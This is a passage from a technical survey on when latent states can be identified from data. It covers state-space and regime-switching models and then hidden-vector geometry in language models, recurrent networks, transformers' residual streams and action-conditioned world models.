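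$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \hat p\big(\psi(x_t) \mid \psi(x_{t-1})\big)\,\big|\det J_\psi(x_t)\big| .$$

Take logarithms, then differentiate once with respect to $x_t$ and once with respect to $x_{t-1}$. The volume term disappears because it doesn't depend on $x_{t-1}$. For Gaussian shocks of constant covariance, what remains is

$$Q^{-1}J_g(x_{t-1}) = J_\psi(x_t)^\top\,\hat Q^{-1}J_{\hat g}\big(\psi(x_{t-1})\big)\,J_\psi(x_{t-1}) .$$

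If we hold $x_{t-1}$ at $x^*$ and vary $x_t$, the left side stays constant. On the right, only the first factor depends on $x_t$, and the other factors are invertible at $x^*$, so the first factor must be constant too. Gaussian shocks can move the state from $x^*$ to any other point, so $\psi$ has the same derivative everywhere and is therefore affine.

A curved map would stretch the shocks more in some parts of the latent space than in others, as $e^x$ did in the mood example, so their variance would no longer be constant. The third condition is needed because the argument relies on dependence over time. If the state did not depend on its past at all, $J_g$ would be zero, successive states would be independent draws from a Gaussian, and the swirl would be possible again.

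The remaining freedom follows from substituting $\hat x_t = Mx_t + c$ into the transition equation:

$$\hat g(\hat x) = M g\big(M^{-1}(\hat x - c)\big) + c, \qquad \hat Q = MQM^\top .$$

If the modeller sets the noise covariance to the identity in both models, the second equation becomes $MM^\top = I$, so $M$ is a rotation or reflection. The shift $c$ stays free because a network can absorb it in its constant terms. A linear model has the same freedom under this convention. Rich nonlinear dynamics don't fix the axes, since rotating a smooth function gives another smooth function. Requiring only a diagonal covariance also leaves the axes undetermined, because one can rescale them until the noise is the same on each, rotate them, and rescale them again.

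*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with three latent variables, ten measured variables and dynamics that switched between three regimes. Only the noise changed between settings. When the noise was constant, the paper's method recovered the latent states almost perfectly up to an affine map, but it matched individual axes less well than when the noise differed between regimes or depended on the past.

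### Noise that reveals the axes

Independent, non-Gaussian shocks can remove the rotational ambiguity. Suppose most days are uneventful, and the rare upsets affect either mood or anxiety but seldom both. A scatter plot of the shocks then looks like a plus sign. After a 45-degree rotation it looks like an X, so a large shock on one axis usually comes with a similarly large shock on the other. The rotated shocks are therefore not independent, and a model that requires independence rules out the rotated axes. Varimax recovers heavy-tailed factors for the same reason.

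The constant shape of Gaussian shocks ruled out curved maps, so models without such shocks need other conditions to rule them out. In 2022 Weiran Yao, Guangyi Chen and Kun Zhang recovered latent variables that influence each other nonlinearly over time, provided that the distribution of the next state varies enough with the past. Hızlı and colleagues extended this work from the states to the transition function, which they write as $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, s_t)$, where $s_t$ contains one noise variable for each latent variable. In their example, a pole is balanced on a cart and the noise is the wind. The distribution of the noise has to change, either between recordings made in different weather or from moment to moment as the wind shifts.

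Each change of conditions adds constraints. The noise variables must be independent of each other in both light and strong wind, and a set of mixed axes that meets this requirement in one condition will usually fail it in another. For $K$ latent variables, the theorem requires at least $2K$ conditions in which the noise differs in sufficiently distinct ways. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems*, that this excludes simple Gaussian densities that look the same after any rotation.

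The resulting guarantee matches each learned axis to one true variable, but each axis may be smoothly distorted in its own way. A modeller could say that an axis represents only anxiety, but not that a rise from 2 to 4 is as large as a rise from 4 to 6. With constant Gaussian noise, by contrast, equal steps along a line are equal in every equivalent model, but the line may represent any blend of mood and anxiety.

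Hızlı and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 20 noise regimes that satisfied the assumptions. The recovered states had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, but the recovered noise reached only 0.64, although the theorem covers both. They also tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with four latent variables, for which the theorem requires at least eight conditions. They trained on only five, which differed in the strength of gravity, and the states still reached 0.95, although the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

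### Regimes with different noise variances

Gaussian shocks can reveal the axes too, if their variances change. Imagine that a patient alternates between calm weeks and weeks of conflict at work. In calm weeks the shocks to mood and anxiety both have variance 1. In the weeks of conflict the variance for anxiety rises to 4, while the variance for mood stays at 1. The covariance matrices are

$$Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

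A 45-degree rotation $R$ leaves $Q_1$ unchanged, so the calm weeks on their own can't reveal the axes. It changes the other matrix to

$$RQ_2R^\top = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&-1.5\\-1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A model restricted to diagonal noise cannot represent this matrix. For a rotation by $\theta$, the off-diagonal entry is $-1.5\sin 2\theta$, which is zero only when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap or flip the axes.

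The same reasoning covers any affine map $M$. If $M$ keeps both covariances diagonal, then

$$M\big(Q_2Q_1^{-1}\big)M^{-1} = \big(MQ_2M^\top\big)\big(MQ_1M^\top\big)^{-1}$$

is diagonal as well. The entries of $Q_2Q_1^{-1}$ are the variance ratios between the two regimes, here 1 and 4. If they all differ, the only directions this matrix merely stretches are the original axes, so $M$ can only reorder and rescale them. If the weeks of conflict multiplied both variances by 4, the ratios would be equal and any rotation would remain possible.

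*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) showed that the latent variables of switching models can be identified up to an affine transformation. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues later used the ratio argument to reduce the ambiguity to order, scale and shift. They require a piecewise-linear readout, independent shocks within each regime, and one pair of regimes in which all the ratios differ. Removing the rotational ambiguity also lets them determine which latent variable influences which in each regime, assuming that all influences take at least one time step.

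With many latent variables, it is hard for a single pair of regimes to give every variable a different ratio, because some of the ratios will be nearly equal. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition by requiring only that, for any two latent variables, some pair of regimes gives them different ratios. For example, suppose four latent variables have noise variances $(1,1,1,1)$ in the first regime, $(1,1,4,4)$ in the second and $(1,4,1,4)$ in the third. No single pair of regimes gives all four variables different ratios, but any two of the variables have different ratios in at least one pair.

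That paper also allows a general smooth readout instead of a piecewise linear one, but this requires stronger assumptions about the dynamics. First, in some region of the latent space, a regime must be more likely to continue than to switch. Second, for each regime, some stretches of data must make it clearly more probable than the others. The paper acknowledges that the second requirement is hard to interpret and hard to extend to arbitrary nonlinear dynamics.

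### Sparse inputs, simple readouts and physical coordinates

A modeller can sometimes use a known outside input to fix the axes. Suppose a drug changes anxiety directly and mood only through anxiety. Its effect on the pair (mood, anxiety) at the next step is then proportional to $(0, 1)$. After a 45-degree rotation the effect becomes $(-0.71, 0.71)$, so a model that lets the drug act directly on only one variable excludes the rotated axes. Congxi Zhang and Yongchun Xie used sparse inputs of this kind in 2025. According to Tolle and colleagues, their result determines the latent variables up to scale. It requires dynamics without random shocks, in a form that the modeller already knows. Experimenters who can set latent variables directly need less prior knowledge of the dynamics.

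A linear readout rules out curved maps between the two models' states without any assumption about shocks. If $y = Cx + d$ in one model and $y = \hat C\hat x + \hat d$ in the other, before measurement noise, then $\hat x$ is an affine function of $x$ whenever $\hat C$ has independent columns. The transition function can still be a flexible network, but the modeller has to assume that the measurements depend linearly on the state. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of latent and measured variables, a smooth map that preserves lengths and angles around every point is affine, so requiring this property of the readout does not allow it to be curved.

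Modellers often combine a linear readout with shrinkage, a penalty on large weights. Whether shrinkage fixes the axes depends on the penalty. In the earlier factor analysis example, the two exams had loadings of $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ on verbal and mathematical ability. After rotation, their loadings are $(0.71, 0.42)$ and $(0.71, -0.42)$ on general ability and a leaning towards one subject.

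| Penalty | Verbal and mathematical | General ability and leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| Product of column lengths | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The sum of squares is the same under every rotation, so penalising it discourages stretched axes but gives no reason to choose one rotation over another. Penalising the sum of absolute values favours readouts with many weights near zero, which here means the first of the two versions. A modeller who gives each latent variable its own penalty strength and fits those strengths to the data is in effect minimising the product of column lengths, which is smaller for the second version. Two reasonable forms of shrinkage therefore lead to different axes for the same exams. The choice of axes is evidence about students only if there is independent reason to think that real abilities affect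 few exams, or that their effects on the exams are uncorrelated.

Engineers can give the coordinates physical meaning, for example by requiring the second latent variable to be the rate of change of the first. This rules out rotations that mix position with velocity but still allows some nonlinear changes of coordinates. For any smooth increasing function $\varphi$, a model can replace position $x$ with $\varphi(x)$ and velocity $\dot x$ with $\varphi'(x)\dot x$, which is the rate of change of $\varphi(x)$, and so satisfy the constraint exactly. Excluding these distortions takes a sensor whose readings have a known relation to position or acceleration.

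In *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification*, Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi (2026) compared models with and without physical structure on a simulated building frame in an earthquake, with only a few acceleration sensors. Including physical structure in the model made the latent states easier to interpret but did not always make the predicted dynamics accurate.

### Whether the assumptions are true of the system

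Each of these guarantees holds only among models that satisfy its assumptions, so it applies to a patient or a brain only if the real system satisfies them too. Critics can fairly say that nobody knows this in advance. For instance, the regime argument needs shocks that affect one latent variable at a time, but a bereavement affects mood and anxiety together. If the shocks are correlated, the method still returns a definite set of axes, but the wrong ones.

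Balsells-Rodas and colleagues answer that modellers can enforce their assumptions through the network's design, for example by choosing activation functions that make the transitions smooth and the readout piecewise linear. This is an advantage over conditions on probability distributions that nobody knows how to build into a model. But the design ensures only that the fitted model meets the assumptions. Two such models with the same predictions will agree with each other, but both can still be wrong about the system.

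Accurate forecasts don't show that a model's assumptions hold. Hızlı and colleagues' method assumes several noise regimes, yet it had the lowest average error of the methods compared on motion-capture recordings of one person walking, which violate that assumption. Its margin over the next best method was within the uncertainty. In other cases, a false assumption makes the forecasts worse. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues trained models on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with the ball's four directions of travel as regimes. One version assumed that the switches between directions do not depend on the ball's position, which is false because the ball turns at the walls. It scored 0.87 out of 1 for labelling the directions in videos it had seen, but only 0.36 for the directions that came next. A version that let position influence the switches scored 1.00 and 0.93.

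A modeller can test some assumptions more directly. Shocks that are Gaussian or have constant covariance keep those properties under an affine map. Under the theorem of Tolle and colleagues, the shocks estimated by any correctly fitted model should therefore have both properties, whichever axes the model uses. If the estimated shocks lack either property, that is strong evidence against the assumptions, but having both is weaker evidence in their favour, because fitting already pushes the estimated shocks towards the assumed distribution.

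The assumption of independent shocks is testable only with three or more regimes. For any two noise covariances, some set of axes makes both diagonal, so two regimes can never contradict the assumption. Three covariances generally have no such axes in common, so finding axes that diagonalize three or more is evidence that the shocks act separately along them.

Other requirements concern what data to collect. Someone studying the cart can record it in many winds, and a clinic can follow patients through different seasons and treatments. Some methods need these conditions to be labelled, but Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-iLaD*, point out that the labels don't carry over to a new condition and that often nobody knows how to define them. Their method instead infers the condition from a few example recordings made under it. It also drops the requirement that each latent variable have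 its own noise source, but it assumes that no random shocks occur along the way, so the condition and the starting state determine the whole course of the latent state. That assumption may suit a pendulum, but it fits patients poorly.

Even when the assumptions hold, they guarantee the correct answer only if the model matches the distribution of the data exactly. Real recordings are finite, and, as Tolle and colleagues note, they determine the dynamics only in the parts of the latent space that the system visits. The fitting method can also introduce errors. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood. In simulations without measurement noise by Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, they recovered the axes less accurately as the number of latent variables grew, while a method that maximised the exact likelihood stayed accurate.

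The amount of data needed also depends on how strongly the conditions differ. With variances of 1 and 4 in the weeks of conflict, axes that are wrong by 45 degrees give the shocks a correlation of −0.6. If one could observe the shocks directly, about two weeks of daily values would distinguish this correlation from zero. With variances of 1 and 1.1, the correlation would be only −0.05, and the same test would need nearly five years of daily values.

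## Hidden vectors in language models and recurrent networks

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read its hidden vectors exactly for every input, whereas a patient's latent state can't be observed directly. It remains open whether two networks that behave identically must have the same hidden vectors, or at least vectors related in a simple way, and whether individual coordinates mean anything or are accidents of training. This matters to researchers who look for concepts in a language model's hidden vectors, because a finding that depends on arbitrary axes may fail in another model with identical behaviour.

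### What equal predictions imply

A language model reads a text $x$ and gives a probability to each possible next token $y$, which is a word or part of one. Its last layer turns the text into a hidden vector $f(x)$ and multiplies it with a vector $g(y)$ for each token:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

Any invertible matrix $A$ gives an equivalent model with $\tilde f = Af$ and $\tilde g = A^{-\top}g$, because $A$ cancels in the product. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma published the converse: if two models of this form make the same predictions, an invertible linear map relates their hidden vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a short proof. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and take log-odds, which removes the sum in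 the denominator:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Equal predictions mean equal log-odds. For hidden vectors with $M$ coordinates, choose $M$ further tokens and put the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ side by side in a matrix $L$. Then $L^\top f(x) = \tilde L^\top \tilde f(x)$ for every text, and if $L$ is invertible,

$$f(x) = L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top \tilde f(x).$$

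The theorem assumes *diversity*, which means that some choice of tokens makes $L$ invertible and that the hidden vectors of different texts vary in all $M$ directions, which makes the map between the models invertible. Nielsen and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates in its hidden vectors.

The remaining freedom can change the angles between hidden vectors. Suppose two texts have the hidden vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every hidden vector and halve the first coordinate of every token vector, the hidden vectors become $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$. A token with the vector $(1,3)$ now has $(0.5,3)$, and its dot product with the first text's hidden vector is still 4. Every probability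 stays the same, but a researcher who uses cosines to measure similarity of meaning would call the texts unrelated in one model and fairly similar in the other.

Normalisation can remove this freedom. Many language models divide the last vector by its root-mean-square size, which gives the vectors for all texts the same length, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If we treat the gain as part of the readout, the vectors before it lie on a sphere, and a stretch would move them off it. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(\sqrt{2},0)$ have equal lengths, but doubling the first coordinate gives $(2,1)$ and $(2\sqrt{2},0)$, which do not. If two such models make the same predictions on enough varied texts, their vectors before the gain can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The predictions therefore determine the cosines between vectors before the gain, but not after it.

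In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that lack diversity or have hidden vectors of different sizes. They proved that a linear map relates equivalent models only on the part of the hidden vectors that affects the predictions. For example, suppose the hidden vectors have three coordinates, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third coordinate never affects a prediction, so it could track the length of the text in one model and be constant in an equivalent one.

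They used this result to explain why certain linear patterns appear in many language models. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so under suitable conditions such a pattern occurs either in all models with the same predictions or in none. The conditions are needed because a pattern that extends into the unused part of the hidden vectors can be distorted in an equivalent model.

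### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can make nearly equal predictions without their hidden vectors being nearly linearly related. They measured the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

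An example with four labels in two dimensions illustrates their construction. In the first model, the token vectors for cat, dog, ship and truck point east, north, west and south. Each has length 10, and each picture gets a hidden vector of length 1 in the direction of its label. The second model swaps the directions of ship and truck and moves their pictures along with them. Both models give the correct label a probability of 0.9999. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "truck" a probability of about 0.00005 and "ship" one of about 0.000000002, while the second model reverses these values. Each label's probability differs between the models by a factor of 22,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.00045 because both labels are so improbable. No linear map takes the first model's hidden vectors to the second's, since a map that keeps east and north fixed keeps every direction fixed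 and can't swap west with south.

As the token vectors get longer, the KL divergence tends to zero but the hidden vectors do not change. Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind and increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the hidden vectors, which would be 1 if an invertible linear map related them, never exceeded 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score on data with one correct label per input and still have hidden vectors that no linear map relates.

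The exact theorem does not extend because it relies equally on the log-odds of all the chosen tokens, including those that are almost impossible in a given context, while the KL divergence gives those tokens almost no weight. Text probably allows fewer such rearrangements than confidently labelled pictures do, because several next words often have substantial probability, and in those contexts a small divergence does require similar odds. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible in language too.

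They also looked for the effect in ten image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The hidden vectors had only two coordinates, and the pictures of each category formed a cluster. Trucks were next to automobiles in all ten networks, but the trucks' other neighbour was ships in one network and horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is evidence that networks with similar performance can have different hidden vectors. Their predictions were not nearly equal, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Using two coordinates also crowds the ten clusters into a plane, where their order matters more than it would in thousands of dimensions.

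Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance between predictions that does limit how dissimilar the hidden vectors can be. It compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. For each label, it rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies across inputs. It does the same for each input across labels, and the distance is essentially the largest of these variations. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the hidden vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $\epsilon$ below 0.25 for two coordinates and below 0.0005 for 1,000. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with two coordinates.

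Larger networks may be more alike in practice. On an artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, again with two-coordinate hidden vectors, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer together under the new distance and had more similar hidden vectors. Roeder and colleagues had observed the same tendency in larger models, but no theorem yet explains it.

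### Recurrent networks: from any linear map to a few sign flips

The softmax theorem applies only to the last hidden vector. Inside a network, the possible changes of axes depend on the operations between layers. Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden vector from step to step, show this most clearly. A standard version with inputs $u_t$ is

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(Ax_t + Bu_t), \qquad y_t = Cx_t ,$$

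where the function $\tanh$ squeezes each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. Without the $\tanh$ this would be Kalman's linear system, in which any invertible change of axes is possible.

The $\tanh$ rules out almost all of them. If two units both have the value 0.76, a 45-degree rotation gives one of the new coordinates a value of 1.08, which no $\tanh$ unit can reach. More generally, suppose a new unit mixes two old ones and still has the required form:

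$$r_1\tanh(z_1) + r_2\tanh(z_2) = \tanh(m_1z_1 + m_2z_2) \quad\text{for all } z_1, z_2 .$$

If $z_2=0$ and $z_1$ grows, the right side tends to 1, −1 or 0, so $r_1$ must be one of these numbers. The same holds for $r_2$. If neither were zero, the left side could get close to 2, which is impossible. Each new unit is therefore a single old unit, possibly with its sign reversed. With two units, there are only eight such changes of axes, compared with infinitely many in a linear system.

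This argument considers only linear changes of axes. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved a much stronger result for networks in continuous time. Under weak conditions, the input-output relation determines all the weights, apart from the order and signs of the units. Their paper *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* treats networks in discrete time as well. Some conditions are unavoidable, because a unit that never affects the output can have any weights, and two units that always carry the same value can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion.

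A fixed axis does not necessarily have a meaning. One unit may respond to a blend of mood and anxiety, and the theorem guarantees only that every equivalent network has a unit that responds to the same blend. The theorem also applies only to networks whose outputs match for all inputs, whereas the outputs of networks trained on a task need to match only on that task. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) found that networks trained on the same task varied in both weights and dynamics. More complex tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights less alike, so networks can have similar dynamics without having similar weights.

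In some modern sequence models, as in Kalman's system, any invertible linear change of the state's coordinates leaves the output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. One example is S4, a layer that Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021. Its state follows a linear recurrence and the nonlinearity comes only after the readout, so the state's axes are arbitrary. The S4 algorithm itself changes these axes to reduce computation.

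Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, makes $B$, $C$ and the size of the time step depend on the current input but keeps $A$ diagonal. As in other linear models with a diagonal $A$, different decay rates fix the axes up to order and scale. Mamba-2 uses a single decay rate for all the state variables in a group, so $A = aI$ and $RAR^{-1} = A$ for every invertible $R$. The recurrence alone would permit any invertible change of axes. But Mamba-2 computes $B$ and $C$ with an elementwise nonlinearity, which generally cannot produce the rotated $B$ and $C$ that a rotated state would need. Whether a state's coordinates are arbitrary can therefore depend on a small detail of the layer's design.

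### Preferred axes in the residual stream

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, contain both kinds of axes. Their feedforward layers apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, which fixes the axes there much as $\tanh$ does in a recurrent network. Between layers, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to through matrices. One can rotate the stream and adjust these matrices to match, so its coordinates should be arbitrary.

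Tim Dettmers found that in trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the kurtosis of the coordinates, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If features point in random directions, each one spreads over all the coordinates, and the kurtosis should be close to 3. In the trained model it was far higher, but after a random rotation of the recorded vectors it was almost exactly 3.

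Normalisation was the first suspected cause of the extreme values, because the standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each by its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. This version also let them rotate the whole trained model by multiplying its matrices by a random rotation. The loss changed by less than it varies between training runs from different random starting points, which confirms that the trained model works equally well in other axes.

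Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared in the axes in which the layers did their computation. This suggested that the training procedure caused the extreme values, and Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights.

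Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first update all the steps are equally large. Suppose two weights have the gradient $(1, 0.1)$. Ordinary gradient descent changes the first weight ten times as much as the second, whichever axes are used for the calculation. Adam changes both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.64, 0.78)$. Adam again takes equal steps on both axes, but in the original axes those steps change only the first weight. Adam's path from a given starting model therefore depends on the axes in which the program stores the weights.

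Later experiments support this explanation. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. They also designed a version of Adam that keeps its gradient statistics in rotated axes. Together with a change to the attention mechanism, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

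Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the effect on pairs of transformers that were exactly equivalent at the start of training. A transformer's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the scores unchanged. The models in each pair initially differed only by such rotations. Gradient descent kept them equivalent apart from rounding error. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. These products don't depend on the choice of axes, so the two models computed different functions. An arbitrary choice of axes at the start of training can therefore affect both which function a network learns and how it represents that function.

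*S2D* (2026) concludes that the extreme size of the large coordinates is a preventable effect of optimisation. But Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found persistently large coordinates in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 and argue that models use them to control the scale of the other coordinates. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. In a test model with 2 billion parameters, capping the values at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss slightly. When the researchers gave the model a separate mechanism for rescaling, the large values shrank and performance improved.

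The two accounts are compatible. A large component in any direction would shrink the others equally well, and if it were spread over all the coordinates, the kurtosis would still be about 3. The need for rescaling can therefore explain why a large component exists, and Adam can explain why it lies along a single coordinate. The coordinate does not stand for a concept in either account.

Preferred axes may also become less common as training methods change. Singh proved that Muon, a newer optimiser, treats all rotations of such a pair of matrices alike. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call Muon state of the art for training language models in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. But developers often still use Adam for some weights, so a model trained with Muon may keep some preferred axes.

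### Belief states and what a linear fit can show

Researchers can predict a whole shape and look for it in any linear view of the hidden vectors, instead of interpreting single coordinates. Adam Shai and colleagues did this in 2024 with small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer knows the process but can't see its state, so it calculates the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the possible belief states form a fractal.

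Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the beliefs. When they applied the map to the trained network's hidden vectors, it reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually over training. This is good evidence that the beliefs can be extracted from the hidden vectors by a weighted sum. The finding doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because after any invertible linear change of the hidden vectors, another linear map recovers the beliefs equally well.

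The softmax theorem doesn't make this result inevitable. Each next-token probability is a weighted sum of the beliefs:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s b_s(x)\, p(y \mid s),$$

where $b_s(x)$ is the belief in state $s$ after text $x$. The last hidden vector, by contrast, is a linear function of the log-odds, so in general a curved map relates it to the beliefs. But where the probabilities vary little, a logarithm is almost a straight line, and a linear fit may succeed simply because the network predicts the next token well. In the fractal example, with three states and three tokens, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief.

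A second process in the same study gives stronger evidence. Some of its belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones, so a network that represented only next-token probabilities could not distinguish them. Shai and colleagues found these states represented separately when they combined the vectors from several layers, but not in the last layer alone. The network therefore carried information about later tokens that it did not need for predicting the next one.

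A linear fit cannot establish the size, angles or proportions of the shape inside the network. The regression stretches and rotates the hidden vectors to bring them as close as possible to the predicted picture, so the regular triangle in the plot comes from the researcher's target. The fit also needs to work on new sequences, because a regression on 64 coordinates can match any shape made of 60 points. Even then, the network may not use the extracted information to make its predictions. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden vectors and observing the effect.

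The fit also does not identify the process that produced the data, because different hidden processes can produce the same distribution of sequences. In 2025 Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai studied networks trained on sequences that have a more compact description in a quantum model, or a still more general one, than in any ordinary hidden Markov model. The networks' hidden vectors matched the geometry of the compact descriptions. This suggests that the geometry follows from the statistics of the sequences, whatever mechanism generated them. The match is not evidence of a quantum source, because the networks were trained on ordinary computers with ordinary sequences.

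Other follow-up work makes more specific predictions about the network. An ideal observer updates the belief one token at a time, whereas attention processes earlier tokens in parallel. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues showed that this parallel processing distorts the belief geometry inside small transformers in predictable ways. Predicting the distortion is a stricter test than fitting the ideal shape, because the distortion depends on how the network computes the belief. In 2026 Shai and colleagues reported that when a process consists of several independent parts, transformers represent the parts in subspaces at right angles to each other. Stretching the axes would destroy the right angles without changing any prediction, so the right angles depend on how training arranged the vectors and not only on what the network predicts.

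### World models that include actions

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, such as an action by a robot or a self-driving car. One popular design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has an encoder $h$ that turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a hidden vector, and a predictor $F$ that calculates the next hidden vector from the current one and the action. They are trained together to reduce the prediction error. An encoder that gave every observation the same vector would make prediction trivial, so one version, LeJEPA, also requires the hidden vectors to have a standard Gaussian distribution.

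Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied when the encoder recovers the true state of the world up to a linear map, but left open whether the predictor learns the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, proved a result for both. They assume that the true state $z_t$ is Gaussian and changes linearly under the action $a_t$,

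$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t ,$$

with Gaussian noise $\xi_t$, and that each observation is an invertible but possibly very curved function of the state. Under two further conditions, every encoder and predictor with the smallest possible error satisfy

$$h = Qz, \qquad F(h,a) = QAQ^\top h + QBa$$

for a single rotation or reflection $Q$. The hidden vectors are thus a rotated copy of the true state. Distances are the same in both, so a planner that picks the action leading closest to a goal makes the same choice in either set of axes.

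The first condition excludes curved distortions. Let $R_\pi$ be the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, $Az_t + Ba_t$. Its smallest eigenvalue must be greater than the square of its largest:

$$\lambda_{\min}(R_\pi) - \lambda_{\max}(R_\pi)^2 > 0 .$$

The square appears because the predictability of curved functions of the state is at most $\lambda_{\max}^2$. Take two independent variables, one slow and one fast, that keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their values respectively at each step, with no actions. The predictable shares of their variance are 0.81 and 0.25. The square of the slow variable has a predictable share of $0.81^2 = 0.66$, so it is easier to predict than the fast variable, and training may produce a state that encodes a curved function of the slow variable instead of the fast one. The condition rules this out, but it isn't strictly necessary, since the errors in simulations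 by Zhang and colleagues changed smoothly as the systems crossed the boundary.

The second condition is that actions must vary in every direction even when the state is the same. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from its target by $z$, and 0.9 of that deviation remains after an hour without heating or cooling. If a controller always applies heating or cooling of $a = -0.4z$, the next deviation is $0.9z - 0.4z = 0.5z$. A model in which the room loses half its deviation by itself and the controller has no effect predicts these data equally well. With the controller off, the first model predicts a next deviation of $0.9z$ and the second $0.5z$. Rotating the state cannot turn one model into the other, because the action affects the temperature only in the first.

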